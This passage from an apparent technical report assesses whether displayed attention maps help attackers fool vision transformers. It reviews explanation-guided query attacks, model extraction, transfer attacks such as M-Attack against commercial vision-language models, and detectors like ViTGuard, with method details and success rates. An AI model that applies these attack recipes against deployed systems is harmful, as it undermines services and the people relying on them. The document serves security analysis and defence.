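| Gradient | Guess | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Gradient | Sampling guide, no signs | 10.0 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Gradient | Surrogate | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
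| SmoothGrad | Guess | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| SmoothGrad | Sampling guide, no signs | 17.7 | 27.1 | 48.6 |
| SmoothGrad | Surrogate | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Guess | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Sampling guide, no signs | 6.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Surrogate | 11.7 | 17.7 | 53.3 |

Most of these percentages are multiples of 1/30, and most of those for the label-only version are multiples of 1/59, so they may have been calculated from 30 and 59 photographs instead of 100. If so, 76.7% is 23 photographs and 6.7% is two. Chance couldn't plausibly produce a difference that large, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

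The raw gradient is by far the most useful explanation, and 76.7% probably understates its value, because an attacker who receives the gradient with every answer could skip the sampling and run PGD directly, using one query per step.

An explanation helps the attacker much less once its signs are removed. The absolute gradient is a nearly ideal map of location, since it gives the sensitivity of every pixel value. Yet with 1,000 queries it raised the success rate only from 6.7% to 10.0%, perhaps one extra photograph, while the same map with its signs raised it to 76.7%. Location helps more when the attacker can make more queries. Quan and colleagues report that the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all without signs, cut the number of queries needed by a factor of three to five, or about two when the attacker saw only labels.

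Attacks that used SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as guesses succeeded quickly on about a quarter of the photographs, but bias in the guesses kept the attacks from succeeding on any more between 1,000 and 8,000 queries. By then, those using the sampling guides, which contain less information but don't have this systematic error, had overtaken them.

Hiding the scores didn't protect the network when it returned signed explanations. An attacker who saw only labels succeeded on 5.1% of photographs after 4,000 queries. The rate was 98.3% when the attacker used the raw gradient as a guess.

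For Grad-CAM, Quan and colleagues describe the results in words and graphs. The savings below are again for the version with scores.

| Explanation | As a guess | As a sampling guide | Through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Over 10 times, then stalls | 3 to 5 times | 10 times |
| Integrated gradients | Over 10 times, then stalls | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor | Limited | 2 to 3 times |
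| Grad-CAM | Poor | Limited | 2 to 3 times |
| LIME | No figure given | Limited | Not possible |

Grad-CAM is useless as a guess, as the formula for the bias predicts, and when the attacker saw only labels, it made the attack worse than having no explanation. An attacker would not use it that way. Its limited value as a sampling guide is more informative, because that is the most natural way for an attacker to use a heat map. Our earlier calculation gave a 2.9-fold saving if the brightest tenth of the patches held 30% of the gradient's squared length. The Grad-CAM result suggests that the real share was lower on this network, or that the sampling made poor use of it.

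The two- to threefold saving through a surrogate is the best evidence that a region map can help an outsider. But the experiment doesn't include an attacker who fine-tunes the same surrogate on the target's labels alone. A surrogate supplies gradients even without explanations from the target, so Grad-CAM may account for only part of the saving. A comparison in the label-only version supports this concern. QEBA, an existing attack that took gradients from five surrogate models and used no explanation from the target, reached 39.0% after 8,000 queries, compared with 18.6% for the plain attack and 32.2% for both the SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients sampling guides. With labels only, Quan and colleagues report a saving through their own surrogate for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not for Grad-CAM.

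Their attacker also gets a fresh explanation with every answer, which a single published map can't provide.

### How good the attack is without an explanation

A threefold reduction in queries means little if the attack without an explanation was inefficient. The one used here samples directions at random from the whole image, and it still fails on 80% of photographs after 8,000 queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2018) had already introduced a better attack that uses no explanation. It exploits the fact that, for most images and models, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. This attack needed two to four times fewer queries than the best methods of the time and failed two to five times less often.

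*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) went further by not estimating gradients. Its attacker changes square blocks of the image at random positions and keeps the changes that help. On ImageNet, this needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the strongest recent attack of its type.

General knowledge about images can therefore save about as much as the absolute-value maps did, and the two savings may overlap. A map that marks a connected region to concentrate on gives the attacker some of the same information as the rule that neighbouring pixels behave alike. Measuring what a map adds requires testing it in an attack that already uses these tricks.

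*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) comes close to doing so. One of its attacks steers the blocks of Square Attack towards areas that a saliency map marks as important. Across three image collections, including ImageNet, its methods used 30% to 60% fewer queries than uninformed versions, a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. This is probably a better guide to how much a good region map helps than the factor of three to five above, though the saliency map came from the attacker's own surrogate, not from the target.

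### Copying the model

Explanations can also help an outsider copy the model for use as a surrogate, and in theory gradients are especially useful for this. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, each of which is either off or adds a linear function of the input to the output. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then jumps. The jump equals that unit's weights, possibly with the sign reversed. The attacker finds each switching point by binary search, recovers the units one at a time, and works out the signs at the end.

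The number of queries grows as $h \log h$ and doesn't depend on the size of the image. With outputs alone, it grows at least as fast as $h$ times the number of pixel values. For 100 units and our photograph, ignoring constant factors, the method needs fewer than 700 queries, compared with about 15 million with outputs alone. It depends on seeing the exact jump in the gradient, which a coarse region map doesn't reveal.

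On real networks, the advantage shrinks as the network gets more complex. Gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy a single-layer network by a factor of 1,000, and a small convolutional network by a factor of 100. For the larger VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, by only a factor of 10. A real attacker may not know the target's design, so Milli and colleagues also tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, and gradients helped very little. SmoothGrad revealed almost as much as the raw gradient, so smoothing an explanation for human viewers doesn't necessarily make it safer.

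Quan and colleagues ran a similar test with all six explanation types. Their attacker knows the target's architecture and holds some of its training images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without explanations needed 10,000 queries to produce a copy whose accuracy was 25 percentage points below the original's. Matching gradient or guided-backpropagation explanations reduced that by 84%, to about 1,600. At $0.25 per query, a figure from a commercial price list, this saves $2,100. However, a copy 25 points less accurate than the original is a poor one, and they didn't test whether inputs crafted with its gradients would fool the original.

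Grad-CAM helped more here than in the evasion attacks. On chest X-rays from a Covid-19 collection, most explanations made no difference and some made the copy worse, but Grad-CAM narrowed the gap in accuracy from 42 points to 30 with 2,000 queries. On motion-sensor readings, it was the only explanation that helped, and only marginally. A region map can evidently provide some information about a model that its outputs don't, at least to an attacker who already knows the architecture.

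The review by Oksuz and colleagues includes one comparison that isolates the effect of explanations relatively well. Yan and colleagues trained copies of a model on predictions alone and on predictions plus explanations. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. Another attack in the review used Grad-CAM or LIME to copy ResNets and outperformed two earlier attacks, but it is unclear how much Grad-CAM contributed because the attacks themselves differed. None of the copied models named in the review is a ViT.

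A rough count suggests that an attention map would add less to a copying attack than a gradient does. A gradient gives the attacker 150,528 numbers per query, and an attention map gives 196. If an ImageNet classifier returns its score for each of the 1,000 classes, the attacker already has about five times as many numbers as the map has. The count doesn't measure how useful each number is, and the attacker might learn things about the early layers from the map that can't be learned from the scores. The map would also matter more if the service returned only a label.

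### Swapping pixels and searching with labels

*XSub* needs only a few queries per photograph. The service returns SHAP values, which measure how much each pixel raises or lowers the class score. Before the attack, the attacker requests explanations for several images of another class and picks the image with the highest SHAP value as a donor. The attacker then replaces the photograph's most important pixel with the donor's.

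On a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, swapping one pixel in this way succeeded 10.3% of the time. Multiplying both the removed and the inserted pixel values by 100 raised success to as much as 79.6%, but the resulting pixel usually doesn't fit in an ordinary image. If a pixel's brightness is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracting 100 times that value gives −59.4, and adding 100 times the donor's value would rarely bring the result back into range. *XSub* doesn't mention any step to correct this. An attacker who has to upload a normal image file probably couldn't use this version, so 10.3% is the more realistic figure.

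Swapping more pixels, with less extreme values, worked better. With 90 pixels and the inserted values multiplied by three, the success rate reached 96.0%, but 90 pixels are almost 9% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the changes are visible. The experiment didn't include swaps at random positions in either case, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed. SHAP values also contain far more information than an attention map, since they have signs and cover individual pixels.

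In principle, an attacker who sees only labels gains the most from any extra hint. In *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Jing, Meng and colleagues (2019) used an explanation to direct such an attacker's random search. They report 64% better attack efficiency than the Boundary Attack. This is a 2.8-fold saving if it means 64% fewer queries, or a 1.6-fold saving (39% fewer queries) if it means 64% more progress per query. Either is in line with the savings from region guides elsewhere.

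The explanation method in this attack needs only the network's outputs, so an attacker could in principle compute the map without the service providing it. That may take many extra queries. RISE needed 4,000 per image in the wafer study, and making them could cancel out all the queries the map saved. A service that displayed the map would then help the attacker substantially by making those extra queries unnecessary.

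### The missing test on vision transformers

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a displayed attention map helps an attacker fool a ViT when the attacker otherwise sees only the model's outputs. This is the central case for this report, and the results for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 apply to it only by analogy.

Several studies come close to testing whether attention maps help an attacker who otherwise sees only a ViT's outputs. Pesce and colleagues give their attacker the outputs and an explanation from a ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), but their attack targets the explanation, not the prediction, and uses pixel-level maps instead of attention maps. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) attacks ViTs together with the tools that explain them, but when its attacker has no access to the target, it builds the altered images on a surrogate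 model. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, transfer an attack that produces a wrong prediction and a false attention map to match. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) uses attention to guide an attack on a black-box target, but the attention comes from the attacker's own convolutional network and ViT.

The analogy with Grad-CAM could overstate or understate how much attention maps help an attacker. Gu and colleagues found that the position of an adversarial patch mattered much less on ViTs than on ResNets, which suggests that a map of important regions would help less against a ViT. Unlike Grad-CAM, raw attention and rollout also don't depend on the class. But attention maps are finer, with 196 patches where Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 normally gives a grid of 7 by 7 cells. An attacker could also train a surrogate ViT to reproduce the target's attention, though nobody appears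 to have tried. Because attention is part of the model's own computation, this might bring the surrogate closer to the target than matching Grad-CAM did.

Testing whether an attention map helps this kind of attacker wouldn't be hard. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) tests query attacks on two ViTs with ImageNet photographs, and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) compares several such attacks on eight models, including transformers. Neither gives the attacker a map. A researcher could run a strong query attack with no map, with the real attention map, with a map that fades from the centre outwards, and with the attention map of a different photograph. The real map would be worth testing twice, once fixed at the start and once updated with each query, because a screenshot gives the attacker a single map, while a live service can return a new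 one for each query.

It would need far more than 30 photographs. To distinguish a success rate of 25% from one of 20%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,100 photographs for each version of the attack, or fewer if every version used the same photographs.

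## Getting the same information without the tool

The marginal risk of showing users attention maps is whatever an attacker would lose if the company stopped showing them. That loss is small if the attacker can get equally useful information by running a public copy of the model's vision encoder, computing a map on a surrogate model, covering parts of the picture and seeing how the model's answers change, or just looking at the picture.

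### Public encoders

Training a good vision encoder is expensive, so many developers start from one that someone else has released. Common choices are OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, both trained on captioned images, and Meta's DINOv2. Several open vision-language models use CLIP encoders. BLIP2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4 use a variant called EVA-CLIP-ViT-G, and LLaVA uses a CLIP model from OpenAI, according to *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025).

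Anyone who knows which encoder a system uses can download a copy. If the developer left the weights unchanged, the copy produces the same attention map, so hiding the map doesn't keep it from this attacker.

If the developer fine-tuned the encoder on private data, the public copy is only a surrogate, and the attacker no longer knows the exact attention weights. Training designed to change attention maps can change them drastically, as it did for CanopyFormer, the forest-marking model. Ordinary fine-tuning probably changes them less because it isn't designed to do so.

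This attacker might work out which encoder the company started from, and roughly how much that encoder has changed since, by comparing the displayed map with the maps that several public encoders produce for the same photograph. That information would help only an attacker who needs to identify the encoder, and recent transfer attacks work without it.

### Transfer attacks on commercial models

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack commercial vision-language models. In their method, M-Attack, the attacker picks a decoy, a picture whose content the model should report instead of the photograph's. At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop of each picture, enlarges both crops, and alters the photograph so that the encoders represent the two crops more similarly. With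 a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of images, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5.

The test for success was generous. The commercial model described the altered photograph and the decoy, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions were. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The description of the altered photograph matched all the keywords people had chosen for the decoy in only 13% of cases on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5.

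M-Attack uses no map, but its changes still gather in the middle of the picture. Each crop covers at least half of the picture's area, so a square crop always includes a central square with sides 41% as long as the picture's, and it rarely reaches the corners. The cropping rule therefore has much the same effect as a fake map with a blob in the centre. Without the crops, the attack matched the decoy more closely on the surrogates but usually failed on the commercial models, which suggests that its changes were overfitted to the surrogates.

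Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved the method and tested it on newer models. They found that a ViT's gradient changes almost completely when the crop moves a little. Even crops that overlapped by 60% had gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1. A ViT cuts its input along a fixed grid, so a small shift puts different pixels into every patch. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, adds two pictures similar to the decoy, and uses four CLIP encoders. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, with a budget of 16/255.

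| Commercial model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 99 |

The attacker gets these results without seeing the target's attention maps or querying it beforehand. The only maps Zhao and colleagues show are from their own candidate surrogates. Attention is concentrated on the main object in the encoders they selected and scattered in those they discarded.

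M-Attack-V2 succeeded on only 53% of 1,000 image pairs against GPT-6 Astra and 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol. With a budget of 4/255, its success rate never exceeded 20% on any of the three GPT-6 models. A strong purification step, in which a generative model largely redraws the picture, cut success rates on three older commercial models from between 67% and 99% to between 6% and 8%. Such a step would protect a provider far more than hiding a heat map would, if the provider could accept the damage to ordinary pictures.

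Small differences between attacks of this kind mean little. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of both 76% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna under what appears to be the same setting. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its attack got Claude 3.5 to report the chosen content 26% of the time, compared with 7% for M-Attack. When Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack on the six models in the table, it succeeded at most 4% of the time, though they had to replace some of the images it relies on because they were unreleased. In *GeoThreat*, using attention from public encoders gained at most 1.2 points over random choice, far less than this variation.

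### Importance maps from a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate can also compute an importance map on it and use the map to guide the attack. In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, did this with integrated gradients. For pixel value $i$ of a picture $x$ and a black picture $b$, they compute

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\times\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f\left(b+\tfrac{k}{20}(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

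where $f$ is the surrogate's probability for the class. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradients, adds up these values over 25 steps and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the total. With DeiT-S as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it fooled the large model ViT-L 86.3% of the time. The same attack with ordinary gradients managed 61.5%.

Most of the 25-point gain must come from averaging the gradient over 20 versions of the picture at different brightness levels, which smooths out some of the surrogate's quirks. Turning the averaged gradients into importance scores has almost no effect, because the attack uses only signs and this step doesn't reverse any. It multiplies the gradients by $x_i - b_i$, which is never negative when $b$ is black. The gain is therefore not strong evidence that importance maps help. Averaging can't help a region map in the same way, because a region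 map has no signs.

*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* compares different maps in Ma's attack, using convolutional surrogates, and its results fit this explanation. With RISE, which produces a region map, the attack fooled a ViT-B 35% of the time. The rate was 81% with ordinary gradients and 85% with integrated gradients.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that an attacker can do better by ignoring part of the attention mechanism. Their Pay No Attention attack treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so within each attention head the gradient passes only through the value vectors.

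They used ViT-B/16 to alter 2,000 photographs, then tested the altered images on other transformers. Ignoring the gradient through the attention weights raised the average success rate from 29.92% to 42.47%. (Another table in the same paper gives the starting rate as 26.97%, which would make the gain larger.) The success rate fell as they restored that part of the gradient in more layers.

The attention weights still matter in this attack because each one multiplies its token's contribution. The attacker gives up information about how to shift the surrogate's attention, but that information evidently transfers badly. Lovisotto and colleagues gained a lot by attacking attention scores directly, but they had the target's own gradients.

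Wei and colleagues also found that updating a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step raised the attack's success rate from 26.97% to 34.92%. ATA, a rival attack that uses Grad-CAM to find important regions and disrupt them, fooled transformers only 1% to 4% of the time, compared with 20% to 35% for a plain iterative attack.

They explain ATA's failure by saying that important regions vary significantly between ViTs. Ma and colleagues suggest the opposite with a photograph for which two convolutional networks and two ViTs all highlight the same main region. One photograph is weak evidence, and a failed attack is only indirect evidence about maps. Both observations could be right if models tend to agree on the object but not on which of its patches matter most. ATA must have other problems too, since it did much worse than an attack that used no map.

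### Covering patches and watching the answers

An attacker who sees confidence scores can make an importance map without a surrogate. The attacker submits the original photograph, then 196 copies, each with a different patch painted grey. The drop in the score for each copy measures that patch's importance. This takes 197 queries, or 50 if the attacker covers blocks of four patches. Splitting the ten most important blocks into single patches would take another 40.

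Unlike raw attention, this map directly shows the effect on the class score. It can miss evidence that appears in several places. For example, covering one of a dog's ears may not change the score if the other is still visible.

In our earlier example, an attacker needed 1,000 queries with a map and about 2,940 without one. If covering patches finds equally good regions, an attacker without the published map needs 1,197 queries, so publishing the map saves the attacker 197 queries instead of about 1,940.

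An attacker who sees only labels has a harder task, because covering one patch rarely changes the label. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, avoid this problem by starting from a photograph with so much random noise that the model already misclassifies it. They define a patch's sensitivity as the smallest fraction of its noise that keeps the photograph misclassified. A value of 0 means the attacker can remove all the patch's noise, and 1 means removing any of it brings back the correct label.

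Measuring this to within 1% takes about seven queries per patch, because each query halves the uncertainty. That makes 1,372 queries for 196 patches. Patch-wise adversarial removal takes far fewer queries. The attacker starts with large blocks and removes all the noise from the one with the most. If the model no longer misclassifies the image, the attacker puts the noise back before moving on to the next block. After trying every block, the attacker halves the block size and repeats the process wherever noise remains.

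The table shows how many queries this took on a small ViT when the search began with blocks of 112 by 112 pixels. The Boundary Attack then used the rest of the 1,000 allowed queries to reduce the noise further.

| Side of the smallest block, in pixels | Average queries spent on removal | Median noise at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 17 | 10.4 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 123 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 249 | 8.8 |

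In the main experiment on the same model, the Boundary Attack alone left median noise of 21.5, and starting with patch-wise removal cut this to 11.1. The table suggests that much of this reduction comes from the first 17 queries or so, when the attacker works with no more than 16 blocks. An attention map might have helped to order the blocks, but it could have saved few queries.

Shi and colleagues found that sensitivity varied greatly across a ViT's patches, which seems to conflict with Gu's finding that position hardly matters. But Gu and colleagues averaged over many photographs and used gradients to optimise the pattern at each position, whereas Shi and colleagues used random noise and mapped sensitivity for a single photograph. Location may well matter more to an attacker who can't optimise the pattern.

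Queries can also produce gradient-valued explanations. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* adds random noise $z_i$ to $n$ copies of a picture and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise that raises the score counts for more in the sum, so the estimate leans towards the gradient. It does so slowly. The cosine similarity with the true gradient was 7.8% with 1,000 copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Adding noise to only a small block of the picture at a time improved the estimate, to as much as 38.5%.

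Even a poor estimate of the gradient can show which parts of an image matter to the model. In deletion tests on a ViT-B, maps made from estimated gradients scored 18.0 and those made from true gradients scored 18.3, where lower is better. The estimates used 1,000 noisy copies of the image by default. RISE scored 16.5 but used 8,000 masked copies, about 40 times as many queries as covering each patch once would take.

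The method doesn't need scores either. The researchers used it to explain how GPT-Vision, which answers in text, classifies pictures. They had GPT-Vision name a category, measured its distance from the correct one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and used that distance in place of a score. The resulting maps often marked sensible features, such as an animal's head, but missed some of the sheep in a picture of a flock. These were a few selected examples, so they show only that an outsider can get a plausible map from a service that returns only text.

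### Looking at the photograph

The simplest substitute for an attention map is to guess from the image what it would show. Last-layer attention maps often pick out the main object, and in an ordinary photograph of a dog, anyone can see where the dog is.

Suppose the dog covers 40 of the 196 patches and includes all of the 20 brightest patches on the attention map. On average, 20 patches picked at random from the dog would include ten of the bright ones, compared with two if they were picked from the whole picture. If the bright patches hold 30% of the gradient's squared length and the rest of the dog holds 15%, a random half of the dog holds 22.5% on average. Picking from the dog therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the map. In the earlier example, the attacker would need about 1,330 probes after looking at the photograph and 1,000 after looking at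 the map.

The example holds only if the attention map highlights the object, which it doesn't always do. Even when it does, that region may have little effect on the model's output, as the deletion test on CanopyFormer showed.

A good test would give one attacker the attention map and another a hand-drawn outline of the object, with everything else the same. None of the attacks described so far includes that comparison.

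People are also worse at guessing what would push a model towards a particular wrong answer. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* estimated which parts of a picture of a house would support the label "church" for GPT-Vision. The map marked part of the sky, perhaps because a steeple would be there. Few people would have guessed that, but an ordinary attention map wouldn't have shown it either, because it doesn't depend on the class.

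### Where a published map would still add something

All of these substitutes can fail at once. A manufacturer might, for example, train its own ViT on private images of circuit boards. Customers can upload 20 pictures a day, and for each one the service returns "pass" or "fail" with a heat map. Outsiders have no public copy of the encoder and can't tell which part of a board matters. Even if the service returned scores, covering 196 patches one at a time would take ten days. The heat map provides some of the same information on the first day.

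A surrogate would probably also be less useful here. Wei and colleagues' full attack, built on ViT surrogates, fooled other transformers 59% of the time, ordinary convolutional networks 43%, and convolutional networks trained to resist attacks 22%. All of these models had learned the same ImageNet classes, so a private model with its own classes and training data is likely to be a harder target.

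Unusual pictures don't protect a general-purpose model in the same way. When Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays, GPT-4o reported the wrong content 97% of the time and Claude 3.7 did so 83% of the time. Public encoders were still good surrogates for these models, even though the pictures were specialised.

An attention map would help an attacker most if the model relies on something nobody would think to look at. Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays has learned to recognise a hospital's printed marker in the corner, because that hospital treats sicker patients. An attacker would look at the lungs, but a single map could reveal the marker. A map of any X-ray from that hospital could do this, not just the attacker's own, because they would all share the same weakness. Even a leaked screenshot might be enough.

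The attacker would still have to check that the bright corner isn't one of the background artefacts that ViTs produce. If the service returns scores, this check takes two queries, one with the marker and one with it covered. Covering the marker could also be the whole attack, in which case the attacker doesn't need to know which way to change any pixel.

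## What attention maps are good for

The X-ray classifier that relied on a hospital's printed marker was an invented example, but heat maps have helped researchers find the same kind of fault in real models. A company that stops making or showing maps may lose some of this benefit. We should judge the benefits as we judge the risks, by asking how much the map added and whether a fake map or another method would have done as well. It also matters who needs to see the map, because if only the developer does, the company can keep it private and an outside attacker gains nothing.

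### Finding faults in a model

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained convolutional networks in the same way to find out what such models had learned. Their 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the other 112,120 came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two sources, medical or not, could help a network tell the groups apart.

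On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The drop showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using one blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side, and sometimes arrows and the edges of the image.

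A highlighted marker might still have little effect on the output, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive X-ray and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. According to the reported p-values, none of the random swaps lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative one more.

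The maps also highlighted the shoulders in COVID-positive images, where the shoulders tended to be closer to the top edge. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. The positive and negative images from Spain differed in the same way, so a network could rely on shoulder position and still do well on them. A map can reveal this kind of fault even when a test at a new hospital misses it.

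This is strong evidence that heat maps can help find faults, because an experiment confirmed the cause that the map suggested. A heat map may not have been the only way to find this fault, though. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back, and these networks altered the markers and image edges too.

The attackers didn't need a published map. They trained their own networks on public images using published methods, then computed the maps themselves. Those maps came from pixel gradients, so the case provides little evidence about how well an attention map would have worked.

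A fault in a public encoder can spread to every product built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP averaged 88.6% accuracy across the two classes. But in one of the two image collections they combined, it flagged 40% of the negative X-rays as positive.

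Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that takes two images and finds the pairs of regions, one in each, that make the encoder treat the images as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, these regions contained printed text. The ordinary CLIP encoder had a similar weakness, since it matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every photograph in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

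A developer can run this check on a public encoder before building on it, and so can an auditor. As with the COVID-19 networks, nobody has to show the product's users a map.

Some of a model's faults don't show up on a map of image regions. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple system for finding defects in manufactured goods, which relied on very fine detail across the image. When they resized the photographs with a better method, which smoothed that detail away, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. They traced the problem with an explanation that separates coarse patterns from fine ones.

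*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a related problem in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The COVID-positive and COVID-negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, which a model could use as a shortcut. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. The researchers found the differences in COVIDx with classifiers trained to detect particular shortcuts. A heat map would probably not have revealed them, because sharpness is a property of the whole image rather than of a particular region.

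Even when a map can show the fault, a viewer has to know how it was made. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited published uses of Grad-CAM on ViTs and found that papers often left out essential details, such as which internal representation was used or whether the heads were averaged before or after being weighted by gradients. An auditor who can run the tool can check these choices, but otherwise has to trust the description that comes with the finished image.

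### Detecting attacks inside the system

Attention can also serve as a defense. Software can use the attention weights for each incoming image to determine whether to reject or alter the image, without drawing a map.

ViTGuard, by Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), starts from the idea that a faint perturbation is fragile. It hides a random half of the patches and has a separate network, trained only on clean images, fill them in from the other half. In a clean photograph, the new patches resemble the old ones, and the classifier's attention changes little. In an attacked photograph, the new patches lack the attacker's changes, so attention should change more. If $a(x)$ is the class token's row of attention rollout for the original image $x$, and $a(x')$ is the same row for the partly rebuilt image $x'$, the detector computes

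$$d(x, x') = \lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert_2$$

and rejects the image if $d$ is above a threshold. In our three-token example, rollout gave the class token a row of (0.356, 0.430, 0.214). Suppose rebuilding the clean image changes it to (0.350, 0.440, 0.210). The distance is then 0.012. If an attacked image goes from (0.20, 0.25, 0.55) to (0.33, 0.42, 0.25), the distance is 0.37, and a threshold of 0.05 separates the two.

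A second detector does the same with the class token's vector instead of its attention. Sun and colleagues also tried two measures that don't use the classifier's internals, one of how much the pixels changed and one of how much the output probabilities changed. The rebuilding network was the same each time, so this ablation isolates what attention adds.

They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. A useless detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The table gives results for a ViT-Base on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For output probabilities, it shows the better of two settings.

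| Attack | Attention | Class token | Pixels | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| Carlini–Wagner (seeks a very small change) | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.627 | 0.946 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.668 | 0.828 |
| Transfer from a ResNet | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.736 |
| Transfer from a small ViT | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.925 | 0.861 |

Attention is most useful for detecting Patch-Fool, which is designed to draw attention to the altered patch. The class token's vector is better for detecting the other four attacks. Attention's usefulness also depends on the model. On CaiT, a ViT variant that adds the class token only in the last layers, the attention detector's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.79, while the class-token detector's stayed above 0.90.

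An attacker who knows about ViTGuard can try to fool the classifier while keeping both distances small. Sun and colleagues built such an attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, it succeeded 55.8% of the time without the detectors and 24.3% of the time with both running and the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images. Rejecting 5% of clean images lowered this to 6.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack fails, but this seems too favorable to ViTGuard at the 1% setting, where more than two-fifths of the attacks that worked before still got through.

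False alarms could also be a problem. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that rejects 1% of clean images raises about 100 false alarms for each attack. Rebuilding an image took 2.4 milliseconds in the tests, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for classifying it, but the extra time is modest for most services.

Protego, by Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), is another detector that people might cite as a benefit of attention maps. It feeds the class token's vector from inside the ViT to a single linear layer trained to tell clean ImageNet photographs from attacked ones. Wu and colleagues tested it on six attacks, including PGD and Patch-Fool, and three ViTs. In their summary, they report an AUC above 0.95 for all six attacks, but their detailed results include two lower values among the 18 combinations of attack and model, 0.925 and 0.931, both on a ViT with 32-pixel patches.

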